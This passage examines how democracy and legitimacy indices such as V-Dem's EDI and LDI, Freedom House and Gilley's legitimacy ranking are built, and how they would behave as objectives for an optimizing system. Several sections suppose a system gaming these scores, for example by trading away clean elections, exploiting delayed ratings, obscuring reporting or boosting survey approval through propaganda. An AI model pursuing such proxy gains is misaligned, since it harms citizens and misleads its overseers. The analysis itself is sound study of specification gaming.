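### What the formula pays for

Suppose an imaginary country scores 1 for both elected officials and suffrage, 0.8 for both clean elections and freedom of association, and 0.4 for freedom of expression because its press is heavily restricted. The weighted sum of these scores is 0.75 and their product is 0.256. The EDI is the average of the two, or about 0.50.

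The formula also determines how much a small improvement in each component raises the EDI. For expression the rate is ½(0.25 + *O* × *C* × *A* × *S*), which is 0.445 per unit. For clean elections it is ½(0.25 + *O* × *A* × *S* × *E*), or 0.285. A gain of 0.01 in expression therefore adds about 0.0045 to the EDI, enough to offset a loss of nearly 0.016 in clean elections. If expression rose from 0.4 to 0.5, clean elections could fall from 0.8 to 0.66 without changing the EDI.

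These exchange rates do no harm when people use the index to describe the world. A researcher who writes that the country scores 0.50 isn't recommending that anyone trade honest vote counting for a freer press, and readers who care about the difference can look up the components. Coppedge and colleagues say that their framework is meant to offer guidance, "not to legislate in an authoritative fashion", and that different tasks call for different choices. But a system that maximizes the index would act on the exchange rates. If it could loosen censorship by 0.1 by letting clean elections fall by 0.13, the trade would raise the index.

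Favoring the weakest component is often sensible, since a country with a censored press probably does have most to gain from freeing it. But the reward for improving one component also depends on the others. If the same country had no elected officials at all, the product would be zero, and each unit of improvement in expression or clean elections would add 0.125 to the index. A system would then get less than a third of the earlier reward for freeing the press, although people living under an unelected government may need a free press more.

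The previous section mentioned that the official formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with five alternatives. A study of, say, democracy and economic growth would therefore probably reach similar conclusions with any of them. But formulas that score existing countries alike can still recommend different changes. For the imaginary country, a purely additive formula with the same weights and a purely multiplicative one give quite different rates:

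| Formula | Country's score | Value of expression, per unit | Value of clean elections, per unit | Loss in clean elections that a gain of 0.01 in expression offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely additive | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| Official | 0.50 | 0.445 | 0.285 | 0.016 |
| Purely multiplicative | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.020 |

The gap between the formulas is wider for unusual combinations of scores. A country with zero for expression and perfect scores on everything else would get 0.75 from the additive formula, 0.375 from the official one and 0 from the multiplicative one. Such countries must be rare, so they barely lower the correlations between formulas, but an optimizer could well produce one.

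### The Liberal Democracy Index

The LDI combines the EDI with a liberal component, which is the plain average of three scores: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. Coppedge and colleagues treat the three as substitutes. If a government stopped answering to parliament and lost 0.3 on legislative constraints, a gain of 0.3 on equality before the law and individual liberty would leave the liberal component unchanged.

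With *P* for the EDI (political scientists call this kind of democracy polyarchy) and *L* for the liberal component, the formula is

LDI = 0.25 × *P*^1.585 + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *P*^1.585 × *L*

Like the EDI, the LDI gives half its weight to a sum and half to a product. V-Dem's researchers chose the exponent to fit one case. People tend to regard a country as a minimal electoral democracy once its EDI is above about 0.5, and the researchers decided that a country at that point with a perfect liberal component should have an LDI of 0.5. If *x* is the EDI raised to the unknown power, then 0.25*x* + 0.25 + 0.5*x* = 0.5, so *x* must be 1/3. The power that turns 0.5 into 1/3 is about 1.585. This exponent lowers the LDI of countries with weak elections, however good their courts are.

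Coppedge and colleagues say they arrived at this formula "tentatively", after long discussion. A different anchor would noticeably change the scores. If they had decided that the same country deserved 0.6, the exponent would be about 1.1, and a country with 0.74 on both the EDI and the liberal component would score 0.63 on the LDI. With the official exponent, it scores 0.57.

Those last figures are close to the ones for the United States in 2025. V-Dem reports that the country's LDI fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and its EDI from 0.84 to 0.74. The formula implies that the liberal component fell from about 0.89 to about 0.74, give or take around 0.02 for rounding. The EDI and the liberal component contributed about equally to the drop in the LDI. If the liberal component had stayed at 0.89, the lower EDI alone would have reduced the LDI to about 0.65.

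Most of the implied fall in the liberal component probably came from weaker constraints by Congress on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that the legislative constraints score lost a third of its value in 2025 and reached its lowest level in over a hundred years. The liberal component averages three scores, so if this one started near 0.9, its loss would account for about 0.1 of the component's total fall of about 0.15.

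The uncertainty is too small to account for the decline. The 68% interval for the 2025 LDI runs from 0.51 to 0.62, and even its upper end is well below the 2024 estimate. The interval for the 2025 EDI runs from 0.69 to 0.79. Of the 25,464 yearly observations in the LDI data since 1789, only 36 show a larger one-year drop. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

The formula again determines how a system tasked with raising the American score would trade one component against another. At the 2025 values, a small gain in the EDI raises the LDI by about 0.82 times that gain, and a small gain in the liberal component raises it by about 0.56 times that gain. The trade-offs extend to the indicators. Political killings lower the liberal component, and media censorship lowers the expression score and so the EDI, so some reduction in censorship would offset an increase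 in killings. Nobody at V-Dem proposed that trade-off, but any formula that adds such things together contains one unless its designers forbid it with a separate rule.

### Late and revised scores

V-Dem rates election-specific indicators only in election years, so the American scores on them for 2025 describe the 2024 elections. V-Dem notes that this limits how far the EDI could fall in a year without a national vote. Nord and colleagues report that the electoral components "remain stable – for now", but at least part of that stability is due to the lack of new ratings for these indicators in 2025. The experts can next record a change when they rate the midterm elections of November 2026.

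A government that damages the voter registry a month after an election can keep its old registry score for years. This delay can also make a harmful strategy look successful to an optimizer. Suppose that a system in the imaginary country above raises expression from 0.4 to 0.5 in a way that reduces clean elections from 0.8 to 0.6. Until the next election, V-Dem's data show only the improvement in expression, and the EDI rises from 0.50 to 0.55. After the election it falls to 0.48, below where it started. If the developer evaluates the system every year, the strategy will at first count as a success, and the system may have repeated it several times before the damage appears in the data.

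Even indicators that experts update every year are published late. Since 2020, V-Dem has released each year's data the following March. If it keeps to that schedule, an action in January 2026 will first show up in a published score in March 2027. V-Dem also recalculates the whole dataset for every release, adding new experts and improving the model, and this corrects figures it has already published. Its *Download the data* page warns that comparing index values from different releases can be misleading. A developer judging a system's work in 2026 would therefore have to take both the 2025 and 2026 scores from the new release, and the next release could revise them both.

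## Do the scores track what happens in politics?

V-Dem's measurement model adjusts for experts who are strict or careless, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If most experts became stricter in the 2010s, their ratings would fall even if no government had changed its behavior. Political scientists disagree about whether this has happened, and the main evidence they argue over is a small decline in the world average. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, puts the average of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) across 167 countries at 0.531 in 2012 and 0.494 in 2022. The average would fall by the same amount if about 31 of those countries each lost 0.2 and the others did not change.

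### Looking for the decline in election results

In 2024 *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a symposium on this question. The lead article, Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for democratic decline in facts that people can record with little judgment. Leaders who ban parties, control the press or put loyalists in charge of elections usually do so to stay in power. If more of them are succeeding, incumbents should be losing elections less often.

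Little and Meng found no such trend. Ruling parties lost elections increasingly often between 1980 and 2000, and the rate has shown no clear direction since. If anything, the winners' average share of the presidential vote and of legislative seats has fallen. An index of whether opposition parties can legally exist and run, and whether voters have a choice on the ballot, rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s and then stayed level. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, again with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

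Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators into a summary index. It kept rising slowly after 2000, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages declined modestly in their later years.

They offered two explanations for the gap and wrote a formal model of each. In the first, all experts receive a common shock to the information they use, such as a surge of news reports about threats to democracy. The result is simple:

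change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

Nobody can separate the two terms on the right using the scores alone, and V-Dem's model can't either, because it compares experts with one another. Little and Meng suggested several ways such a change could come about. Phones and social media make abuses easier to see, even if their number is constant. Experts may also judge the same abuse more severely than they used to, or be inclined to fit their own country into a story about global decline.

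In the second model, a leader chooses between blatant and subtle ways of undermining democracy. If leaders have switched to subtle ones, experts may notice changes that don't show up in election statistics. Little and Meng could not rule this out, but they doubted it because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning more often and by larger margins. They acknowledged that incumbents may have governed worse and become less popular, so that manipulation only kept their results from getting worse. They knew of no evidence either way.

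### The judgments behind the counts

Ten researchers, several of them leaders of V-Dem, replied in the same symposium. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues argued that countable indicators also contain hidden judgments, such as how to count independent members of parliament or which round of an election to use. One of Little and Meng's main sources was NELDA, a dataset on national elections. Its creators had two people code about a fifth of the cases, and the pairs agreed 83 percent of the time on average, but only 58 percent of the time on the least reliable indicator.

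Knutsen and colleagues also distinguished agreement from accuracy. If a rule counted a country as democratic whenever its official name contained the word "democratic", everyone who applied it would get the same result, but it would wrongly count North Korea as a democracy.

Their most striking example was China, which scored a perfect 1.00 on Little and Meng's summary index every year from 1982 to 2017. Only four of the twelve indicators had data for China, and all four were easy to satisfy. The score fell to 0.75 when China abolished presidential term limits in 2018. In 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, China's EDI was 0.10. Turkey's highest score on the summary index, 0.95, was for 1980, when the army seized power.

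Little and Meng had warned that their index was meant only to summarize global trends and should not be used to score single countries, which is a fair defense of their article. But an objective has to work for single countries, and a system trying to raise this index would have found nothing to improve in China in 1989.

Missing data could also bias the global trend. Knutsen and colleagues found that the countable indicators were missing more often for countries whose EDI was falling, so an average over the remaining countries would understate any decline.

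They then tested whether V-Dem's own ratings reflected a shared mood among raters. Such a mood should lower most countries' scores together, but between 2012 and 2022 the EDI clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because V-Dem's scale compresses differences at both ends, so a uniform increase in strictness would mostly affect countries in the middle. The differences between indicators are harder to attribute to mood. Ratings of censorship and the repression of civil society were among those that fell most often, while ratings of vote buying and election authorities' capacity were among those that fell least.

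Experts can also revise their old ratings when they return to code a new year. If they had grown gloomier, some should have lowered their earlier ratings. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 releases and found that fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had changed any of the relevant scores, with no consistent lean toward pessimism. But experts who haven't noticed their standards drifting have no reason to revise their old ratings.

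### Predicting the experts from observable facts

Weitzel and colleagues combined expert judgment with observable facts. Two of them, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, had also signed the reply to Little and Meng. The team trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each country's democracy score from 26 observable features. Most were about elections, including vote shares, seat shares, turnover and the number of consecutive elections held. The training data stopped before 2000, when few people were talking about democratic backsliding. The model then predicted scores for later years from the observable features alone, so later changes in the experts' mood could not affect its predictions.

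The table gives world averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Year | V-Dem EDI, actual | V-Dem EDI, predicted | Freedom House, actual | Freedom House, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2017 | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.652 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

V-Dem's expert scores and the predicted scores stayed close until about 2013 and then diverged. The average expert score fell by 0.037 between 2012 and 2022, while the average predicted score rose by 0.009. The predicted scores did fall after 2017, but by less than half as much as the expert scores. Weitzel and colleagues stressed how small the differences were and concluded that "stasis" described the period better than backsliding.

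Freedom House's scores departed much further from the predictions, mainly after 2005. Around that time, the organization reworded some of its questions and guidelines and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues concluded that the scores probably do not reliably measure change over time. A system rewarded for raising them could gain or lose reward because Freedom House changed its questions, guidelines or staffing.

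The method can show whether an index has been consistent, but not whether it is right. It assumes that the observable features of a political system still relate to the unobservable ones as they did in the twentieth century. That assumption may have failed in the countries that matter most, including Hungary, India and Turkey, where the predictions are clearly more favorable than V-Dem's ratings. The model cannot show whether V-Dem's experts have become too harsh on these governments or the governments have learned to hold regular elections while weakening what makes those elections fair.

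### What the two sides agreed on

By the end of the symposium, the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggested. In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng noted that no one had disputed their central finding that electoral competition had not declined worldwide. They accepted that some countries had become less democratic, and their original article had named Hungary and Venezuela. Everyone recognized that defining democracy more broadly or giving large countries more weight makes the trend look worse. Little and Meng also acknowledged that shared bias and missing indicators might each explain part of the gap.

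They praised the bias tests but noted that none directly checked whether all experts' standards had gradually shifted together. They also reasonably asked their critics why, if leaders in many countries have weakened rights and the press, those leaders aren't staying in power longer.

All the measures agree on large changes, such as the spread of democracy at the end of the Cold War, but they differ on changes of a few hundredths in the world average, where a real decline looks the same as modestly stricter scoring. A system working on one country for a few years would usually change the index only slightly, in the range where the evidence is least clear.

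### An experiment on V-Dem's experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tried to test for shared pessimism directly. They invited the experts who coded for V-Dem in 2024 to take a short extra survey. Of the 334 who completed it, 88 percent believed democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Those who were gloomier about the world also tended to be gloomier about their own country, but this doesn't show which belief caused the other, since someone who studies a country in decline may generalize from it.

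Marquardt and colleagues randomized the order of the questions to isolate the effect in one direction. About half of the experts had to think about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and the others rated their own country first. Both groups also rated the trend in their country's restaurants, which global democracy should not affect. Each question had five answers, from "substantially declined" to "substantially increased", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

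| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect on democracy is not statistically significant, while the effect on restaurants is. Marquardt and colleagues took this to mean that experts can keep global impressions out of their judgments on subjects they know well. This is possible, but the interval for democracy includes −0.08, the estimated effect on restaurants, so the data are also compatible with the same effect on both.

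The experiment makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. Adjacent answers are 0.25 apart, so even the lower end of the interval is an effect of less than half a step. But the experiment cannot exclude an effect of a few hundredths, which is the size of the disputed decline, although the two scales are not directly comparable. The treatment was also weak, because one question about the world can't much affect an expert who has read about democratic decline for ten years, and most of the comparison group was already pessimistic. The comparison also could not reveal a slow rise in standards, which would have affected both groups equally.

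Only about 20 percent of the eligible experts answered. Marquardt and colleagues found no clear sign that these experts were more likely than the rest to work on declining countries or to have coded their own country more harshly. This is reassuring, but the two groups may still differ in other ways.

Marquardt and colleagues also compared the survey answers with how the same experts' V-Dem ratings had changed between 2012 and 2023. Experts' views of their own country predicted the changes better than their views of the world did. In a simulation, a panel as pessimistic about the world as the real one lowered the liberal democracy indicators by 0.03, and an equally optimistic panel raised them by 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. They described this relationship as small, but the average change in the experts' real ratings of those indicators was also only −0.03, so an effect of that size would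 not be negligible if pessimism caused the lower ratings. The simulation is based on correlations, so it can't show whether pessimism did.

### One American year on three scales

Raters can disagree much more about a single country than about the world average. All three major raters lowered their scores for the United States between 2024 and 2025.

| Index | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale |
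|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| EIU Democracy Index (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |

Part of the difference comes from what the indices cover. The largest changes in the US in 2025 were in limits on the executive, which count for a lot in the LDI. Freedom House adds up the answers to 25 questions, which also cover topics such as corruption and property rights. The EIU gives political participation and political culture each the same weight as civil liberties. If Congress stops checking the president, only a few of the answers in these broader indices are likely to change, so their totals would probably fall less than the LDI.

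The formulas also affect the scores. Freedom House and the EIU add or average their items, while V-Dem also multiplies some of its components. A plain average of the LDI's two main parts would have fallen by about 0.125, so roughly 0.05 of the 0.18 drop comes from V-Dem's formula.

Freedom House's coarser scale may explain some of the remaining gap. A Freedom House analyst who thinks a situation has become somewhat worse must either take a whole point off a four-point question or leave the score unchanged. V-Dem combines several experts' ratings on a continuous scale, so its score can move when only some of them change their ratings. Freedom House and V-Dem also rely on different people, who may have judged the year differently. We can't tell from the scores how much of the gap comes from those differences in judgment.

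The same percentage drop can mean different things on different scales, so the table does not show that V-Dem exaggerated or that the others missed something. Agreement on the direction is useful evidence for a reader, but a system that had to weigh damage to American democracy against another goal would also need a measure of its size. A system designed to stop whenever a country lost more than 5 percent of the scale in a year would have stopped under V-Dem's index and continued under the other two.

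### The average citizen and the typical country

People can also draw very different conclusions from the same dataset. In the 2026 *Democracy Report*, Nord and colleagues wrote that the level of democracy for the world's average citizen was back to its 1978 level. V-Dem's Steering Committee, summarizing the same data, said that most countries were about as democratic as in 2015. The report includes a disclaimer that its views are not the official position of the committee or of V-Dem as a whole.

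Both statements can be true. The level for the average citizen is an average of country scores weighted by population, so a large country counts for much more than a small one. The committee's statement counts countries, so India and Iceland count equally.

In a hypothetical group of ten countries, each scores 0.6 and one has 40 percent of the people. If that country falls to 0.4 and the other nine don't change, the average across countries drops by 0.02, to 0.58, while the average weighted by population drops by 0.08, to 0.52. If both averages had been rising by 0.01 a year, the fall would erase two years of gains in the first and eight years in the second.

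In real data, a change in a populous country's score also moves a population-weighted average more than an average that counts countries equally. India has about 18 percent of the world's people, so a fall of 0.1 in its score lowers the population-weighted average by 0.018 but an equal-weight average of 179 countries by less than 0.001. The United States has about 4 percent, and its fall of 0.18 in 2025 lowered the two averages by about 0.007 and 0.001. Little and Meng found that recent trends looked worse when they weighted countries by population, but this result depended heavily on India and China. Without those two countries, the declines in the V-Dem and Freedom House averages were somewhat milder.

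Besides using different weighting, the two summaries compare 2025 with different years. A statement about most countries also leaves out how far the others have fallen. In the count by Knutsen and colleagues for 2012 to 2022, a few dozen countries declined while most stayed roughly where they were.

Researchers can publish both averages, but an objective must use one. If a system maximized the citizens' average, an improvement in India would count several thousand times as much as the same improvement in Iceland. If it maximized the countries' average, the two would count equally, and the system would probably concentrate on small states, where the same effort would raise scores more. Population weighting, which may seem more democratic, assumes that a country's score describes conditions for everyone who lives there. Little and Meng pointed out that conditions can vary a great deal within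 large countries, which dominate the population-weighted average.

### Language models as raters

V-Dem's experts rate countries once a year. A system that compared thousands of possible actions would need a score for each predicted result within seconds, so its developers would probably use a language model to produce the scores.

Weidmann, Faulborn and García tested how well this works in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*. They gave two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, the wording of 53 V-Dem questions and asked them to rate 171 countries for 2023. The models received no documents about the countries, so they relied on what they had learned in training. The ratings cost less than €150, while human experts would probably have cost tens of thousands.

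Weidmann and colleagues measured how closely a model's ratings on the 53 indicators rose and fell with V-Dem's within each country. The correlation averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama 3.1, so even GPT-4o's ratings accounted for only about 40 percent of the variation in V-Dem's.

Each model also tended to err in one direction. GPT-4o's ratings were on average 0.28 levels lower than the experts' and were too low in about 80 percent of countries. Llama 3.1's ratings were on average 0.5 levels higher and were too high in 97 percent. Both models matched the experts almost perfectly where the experts agreed with one another, and made larger errors where the experts disagreed. In a preprint of the paper, Weidmann and colleagues reported that experts disagree most about poorer and less democratic countries. Disagreement over Rwanda and Libya, for example, was about five times as great as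 over Switzerland and Denmark.

A constant error would do little harm to an objective because it would cancel out when the system compared outcomes, but an error that grows with uncertainty would not. If the pattern across countries also holds for changes within a country, a system with Llama 3.1 as its rater could raise its score by making politics harder to judge, for instance by reducing the amount of reliable reporting.

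In the preprint, averaging the two models' scores reduced the mean difference from the experts to about 0.1. This worked only because one model happened to be too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. Developers would have to measure these biases against human experts first, and again whenever they changed models.

More recent models have not improved the results much. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test with GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The average correlations were 0.68 for JEV, 0.63 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.59 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o when recalculated in the same way. None of the three newer models is among the strongest of 2026, so a stronger one might do better. But all three are extremely cheap. At the prices Denney and DiGiuseppe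 paid, JEV can answer all 53 questions for 171 countries in three or four minutes for about 18 cents, so a developer could afford to have it rate every plan that a system considered.

The models did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year, and this failure matters more for steering than the average correlation does. Most features of a country's politics get the same rating two years in a row. If 95 percent of ratings stayed the same, a rater that repeated last year's ratings would be right 95 percent of the time and miss every change. A researcher could still use those ratings for a rough map of the world's democracies. But they would be useless to a system that learns by comparing the scores before and after an action, because the score would stay the same whether the action had freed the press or closed it.

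Language models' knowledge of culture may have a similar weakness. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, a 2026 study, compared four models with the World Values Survey and found them accurate about differences between places but unreliable about changes over time.

The correlations may also overstate how well the newer models rate politics. V-Dem published its ratings for 2023 in March 2024, so models released in 2026 may have seen them in training. Weidmann and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a year whose ratings V-Dem published after both of their models' training data ended. Even so, ratings for 2022 and earlier were already public, and for most indicators an old rating is a good guess at the next one. A model that has memorized V-Dem's published ratings can therefore match them closely and still do poorly on cases V-Dem has not yet rated, which are the only cases where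 an automated rater would be needed.

Giving language models evidence instead of relying on their memory might help. *From Text to Events* (2026), a preprint, describes using a language model to turn Freedom House's country reports from 1990 to 2024 into structured data on political events. Such data could show what a government did and when, though they would also reflect any changes in what Freedom House chose to report. Seraphine Maerz, of the University of Melbourne, has proposed that language models give V-Dem's experts background information and references for each rating, which the experts would verify. V-Dem's experts do not currently record the facts behind their ratings, so this would also make their work easier to check.

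Both approaches depend on reports of past events. A system choosing between plans needs scores for their future results, so it would have to predict those results and then have its own predictions rated.

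## Measuring legitimacy and civic vitality

Reports of past events can show whether an election took place or a newspaper closed. There is no comparable record of legitimacy, because it depends on what people believe about their rulers, or on whether the rulers deserve that belief. Records of civic vitality, such as directories and membership lists, are plentiful, but they don't show whether the members helped or harmed democracy.

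### The right to rule and belief in it

The German sociologist Max Weber studied legitimacy as a matter of belief. Rulers had it if their subjects accepted their commands as binding, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or respect for legal rules. David Beetham objected in 1991 that this leaves out people's reasons for believing. He argued that if Weber's definition were right, the communist governments of Eastern Europe must have fallen because of poor public relations, and not necessarily because of anything wrong with how they ruled. He proposed three tests: whether rulers gained and use their power according to the rules, whether beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and whether people have shown consent by their actions.

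Because a government can also shape shared beliefs, philosophers who ask about the right to rule usually want a standard that doesn't depend on those beliefs. John Rawls held that political power is proper when it follows a constitution whose essentials free and equal citizens could reasonably be expected to accept. Allen Buchanan required a government to do a credible job of protecting basic human rights, to respect those rights while doing so, and to be democratic where democratic institutions are available. Under both accounts, greater public approval alone doesn't give a government the right to rule.

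In an imaginary country, the government has jailed several reporters, and 40 percent of citizens tell a survey that the state respects human rights. The government then takes over the last independent television station, which starts calling the reporters foreign spies. Half of the doubters get their news from that station and change their minds. These converts are 30 percent of the population, so the survey figure rises to 70 percent. The police then question a few people who complained about the takeover. Half of the remaining doubters start giving interviewers the answer they think the government wants, and the figure reaches 85 percent.

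On Buchanan's account, the government's claim to rule has weakened at each step, because it has added censorship and intimidation to wrongful imprisonment, yet the survey result has more than doubled. Researchers could correct some of this by wording the survey so that nobody can tell how any one person answered. Some of the frightened 15 percent might then say what they think. But the 30 percent who changed their minds are sincere, and no survey technique will change their answer.

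Public belief in a government's legitimacy can also fall while its right to rule grows. If a new government frees the station, its reporters may uncover corruption, and approval of the state may drop. In that case, a system rewarded for higher approval in surveys would be penalized for press freedom.

Citizens' belief that a government has the right to rule is still relevant to whether it does, since many theories give weight to consent. But consent given in ignorance or fear counts for little. A survey of this belief is good evidence of a right to rule only where citizens can find out what the government does and criticize it safely. The imaginary government raised its score by destroying those conditions.

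### Gilley's ranking of 72 states

*The meaning and measure of state legitimacy* (Gilley, 2006) is one of the most serious attempts to score legitimacy across countries. It covers 72 states that contained 83 percent of the world's people, using data from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Gilley measured legitimacy by how far citizens treat their state as rightfully holding and using power. Following Beetham, he divided legitimacy into three parts.

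| Part | Weight | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Views of legality | 25% | Survey answers about respect for human rights, the police and the civil service |
| Views of justification | 50% | Three survey questions about the political system; the share of protests that involve violence |
| Acts of consent | 25% | Turnout in national legislative elections; the share of central government revenue from taxes on income, profits, capital gains and property |

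Gilley counted turnout as consent because a single vote almost never decides an election, so people who vote are probably expressing some acceptance of the system. Gilley also counted income and property taxes, which people can evade more easily than sales or export taxes, on the assumption that a state which relies on them has citizens who are fairly willing to pay.

However, Gilley changed Beetham's first test from whether rulers follow the rules to whether citizens think they do. The index therefore relies on citizens' beliefs, which propaganda can affect.

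Denmark came first with 7.62 out of 10 and Russia last with 2.27. Nine of the top ten were Western democracies, and the other was Azerbaijan, in ninth place. China came thirteenth, ahead of Britain (18th), New Zealand (23rd) and France (33rd). Gilley called Azerbaijan a failed democracy and China a dictatorship, and described them as the two biggest outliers.

Gilley also published a total for each country that counts the three parts equally, which makes it possible to work out the score for views of justification. If *U* is that total and *W* is the weighted one, the score is 4*W* − 3*U*. Azerbaijan's score is 8.9, the highest of all 72 states, and Denmark's is 7.3. Azerbaijan averaged only 6.0 on the survey questions, so a low share of violent protests probably raised its score. Protests may stay peaceful because citizens trust the state or because they fear the police, and the indicator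 doesn't distinguish between the two.

A third version of the index used only the six survey questions. Egypt (8.64), China (8.50), Jordan (8.39) and Tanzania (8.27) all scored above Denmark (8.20). Mass protests forced out Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in early 2011. Egyptians may have changed their minds in the decade between the surveys and the protests, or many may never have told interviewers what they thought.

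Gilley warned that fear, repression and poor information might distort the scores of authoritarian states, and he considered qualitative study indispensable for any single country. He also noted that his definition of legitimacy implies that citizens can make autonomous judgments, but none of the nine indicators measures whether they can.

### Problems with the index

Gilley gave justification double weight partly for theoretical reasons and partly because it correlated most closely with a World Bank measure of political stability. He then cited the finished index's 0.64 correlation with stability as evidence that the index was valid. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had already chosen the weights partly for their correlation with stability. Stability is also a doubtful guide to legitimacy in either sense, since effective repression can produce it too.

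Across countries, the survey answers about legality and about the political system have a correlation of 0.72, but turnout and protest violence have almost no relation to either. Gilley had already argued that the parts of a definition don't need to move together, just as income and education are both part of social status even when a person has only one of them. That is a reasonable defense of a descriptive index, but it also means that a system could raise the index through one part and leave the others unchanged. For example, fining people who don't vote would increase turnout, which Gilley's index would count as a sign of consent.

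Different ways of measuring legitimacy can also produce rather different results. Gilley's *State Legitimacy* (2012), an update covering 52 countries, compares two sets of scores for eight Latin American countries. Scores from Mitchell Seligson and John Booth's method correlated at only 0.55 with scores from a replication of Gilley's. Eight countries are too few for a precise estimate, but two good measures of the same thing should agree more closely. The disagreement may not be only about technique. Harfst and Wiesner's *Measuring political legitimacy in two dimensions* describes two separate research traditions, one concerned with institutions and the other with political culture.

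Legitimacy depends on why people support the state, and no choice of indicators solves that problem. Gilley says that a citizen who supports the state because it creates jobs for the country is expressing a view about its legitimacy, while one who supports it because he has a job is not. Both could give the same answer to every question in his survey data. The index correlated at 0.43 with people's satisfaction with their own finances, which troubled Gilley because it suggested that private interest had affected the scores. Interviewers could ask people to explain their support, but someone would still have to decide which explanations were public-spirited enough.

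### Why Putnam counted clubs

Civic vitality looks easier to score because much of it can be counted. Researchers have used the number of associations per thousand residents, the share of people who belong to one, and hours of volunteer work. The political scientist Robert Putnam popularized such counts. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), he compared Italian regions by their sports and cultural associations, newspaper readership, referendum turnout, and use of preference votes for individual candidates, and found that regional government worked better where civic life was stronger. He later treated the decline of bowling leagues in the United States as a bad sign for democracy there.

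*Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic* (Berman, 1997) summarizes two reasons Putnam gave for counting associations. Associations teach their members to cooperate and to care about more than their own interests, and a dense network of them helps a society express its demands and act on them together. In Putnam's view, even a nonpolitical association such as a choir or a bird-watching club would count, provided it wasn't organized around vertical bonds of authority and dependency.

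V-Dem's core civil society index combines three expert ratings: how freely organizations can form and operate, whether the government represses them, and how widely people take part in them. The first two describe how the state treats organizations, so the index largely measures freedom. V-Dem asks separately about movements that want to overthrow the political system and leaves the answer out of the index.

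Long before Putnam, Weber urged his colleagues to study German associations of every kind, beginning with the bowling club, but he didn't think that having more of them always meant much. He thought that a man who expresses powerful feelings in song every day, with no connection to anything he does, easily becomes a good citizen in a passive sense.

### Berman on the Weimar Republic

Germany between the wars is a hard case for Putnam's theory. The country was famous for its clubs, and their number grew during the 1920s, yet its democracy collapsed in 1933. An earlier generation of scholars, including Hannah Arendt and William Kornhauser, had blamed a lack of associations, which they thought left people isolated and open to extremists. Berman argued instead that Germany's many associations contributed to the collapse.

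She used historical research on German associations from the mid-nineteenth century to the Nazi takeover. In her account, middle-class Germans lost faith in their political parties, especially after the inflation of 1922 and 1923, and put their energy into clubs instead. Socialists, Catholics and middle-class Protestants joined separate choirs and bird-watching societies. Club life gave people skills and friendships, but mostly within their own group, and it drew them further from the parties that might have defended the republic.

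The Nazis won only 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928. They recruited people who already belonged to many clubs, used their contacts to learn what each group feared, and placed supporters inside organizations they wanted to control. In Marburg, a university town, at least one in four voluntary groups had a Nazi member by January 1933. The party also gained positions in the leadership of the Reichslandbund, a farmers' organization with 5.6 million members, which endorsed the Nazis in 1932.

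The Stahlhelm, one of Berman's examples, would have done well on most scales of civic vitality. This veterans' association had over half a million members from different classes and regions, encouraged them to participate and had a fairly democratic internal structure. But in its 1927 manifesto it demanded rearmament and territory for German expansion, which makes it a particularly awkward case for anyone designing a measure.

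A study of one country can't separate the effect of clubs from the effects of the Depression, the inflation and Hitler's political skill, and Berman acknowledged that all of these mattered. Her history shows how clubs could have helped the Nazis but not how much difference they made.

### Clubs and Nazi recruitment in 229 towns

Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, tried to measure the difference. They asked the archives of German towns for city directories from the 1920s, which listed local clubs alongside banks and doctors. Directories survived for 229 towns, and in them the researchers counted 22,127 associations, leaving out political and religious ones. They compared the number of associations per thousand residents in each town with how quickly people there joined the Nazi Party between 1925 and January 1933, which they estimated from a random sample of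 party membership cards.

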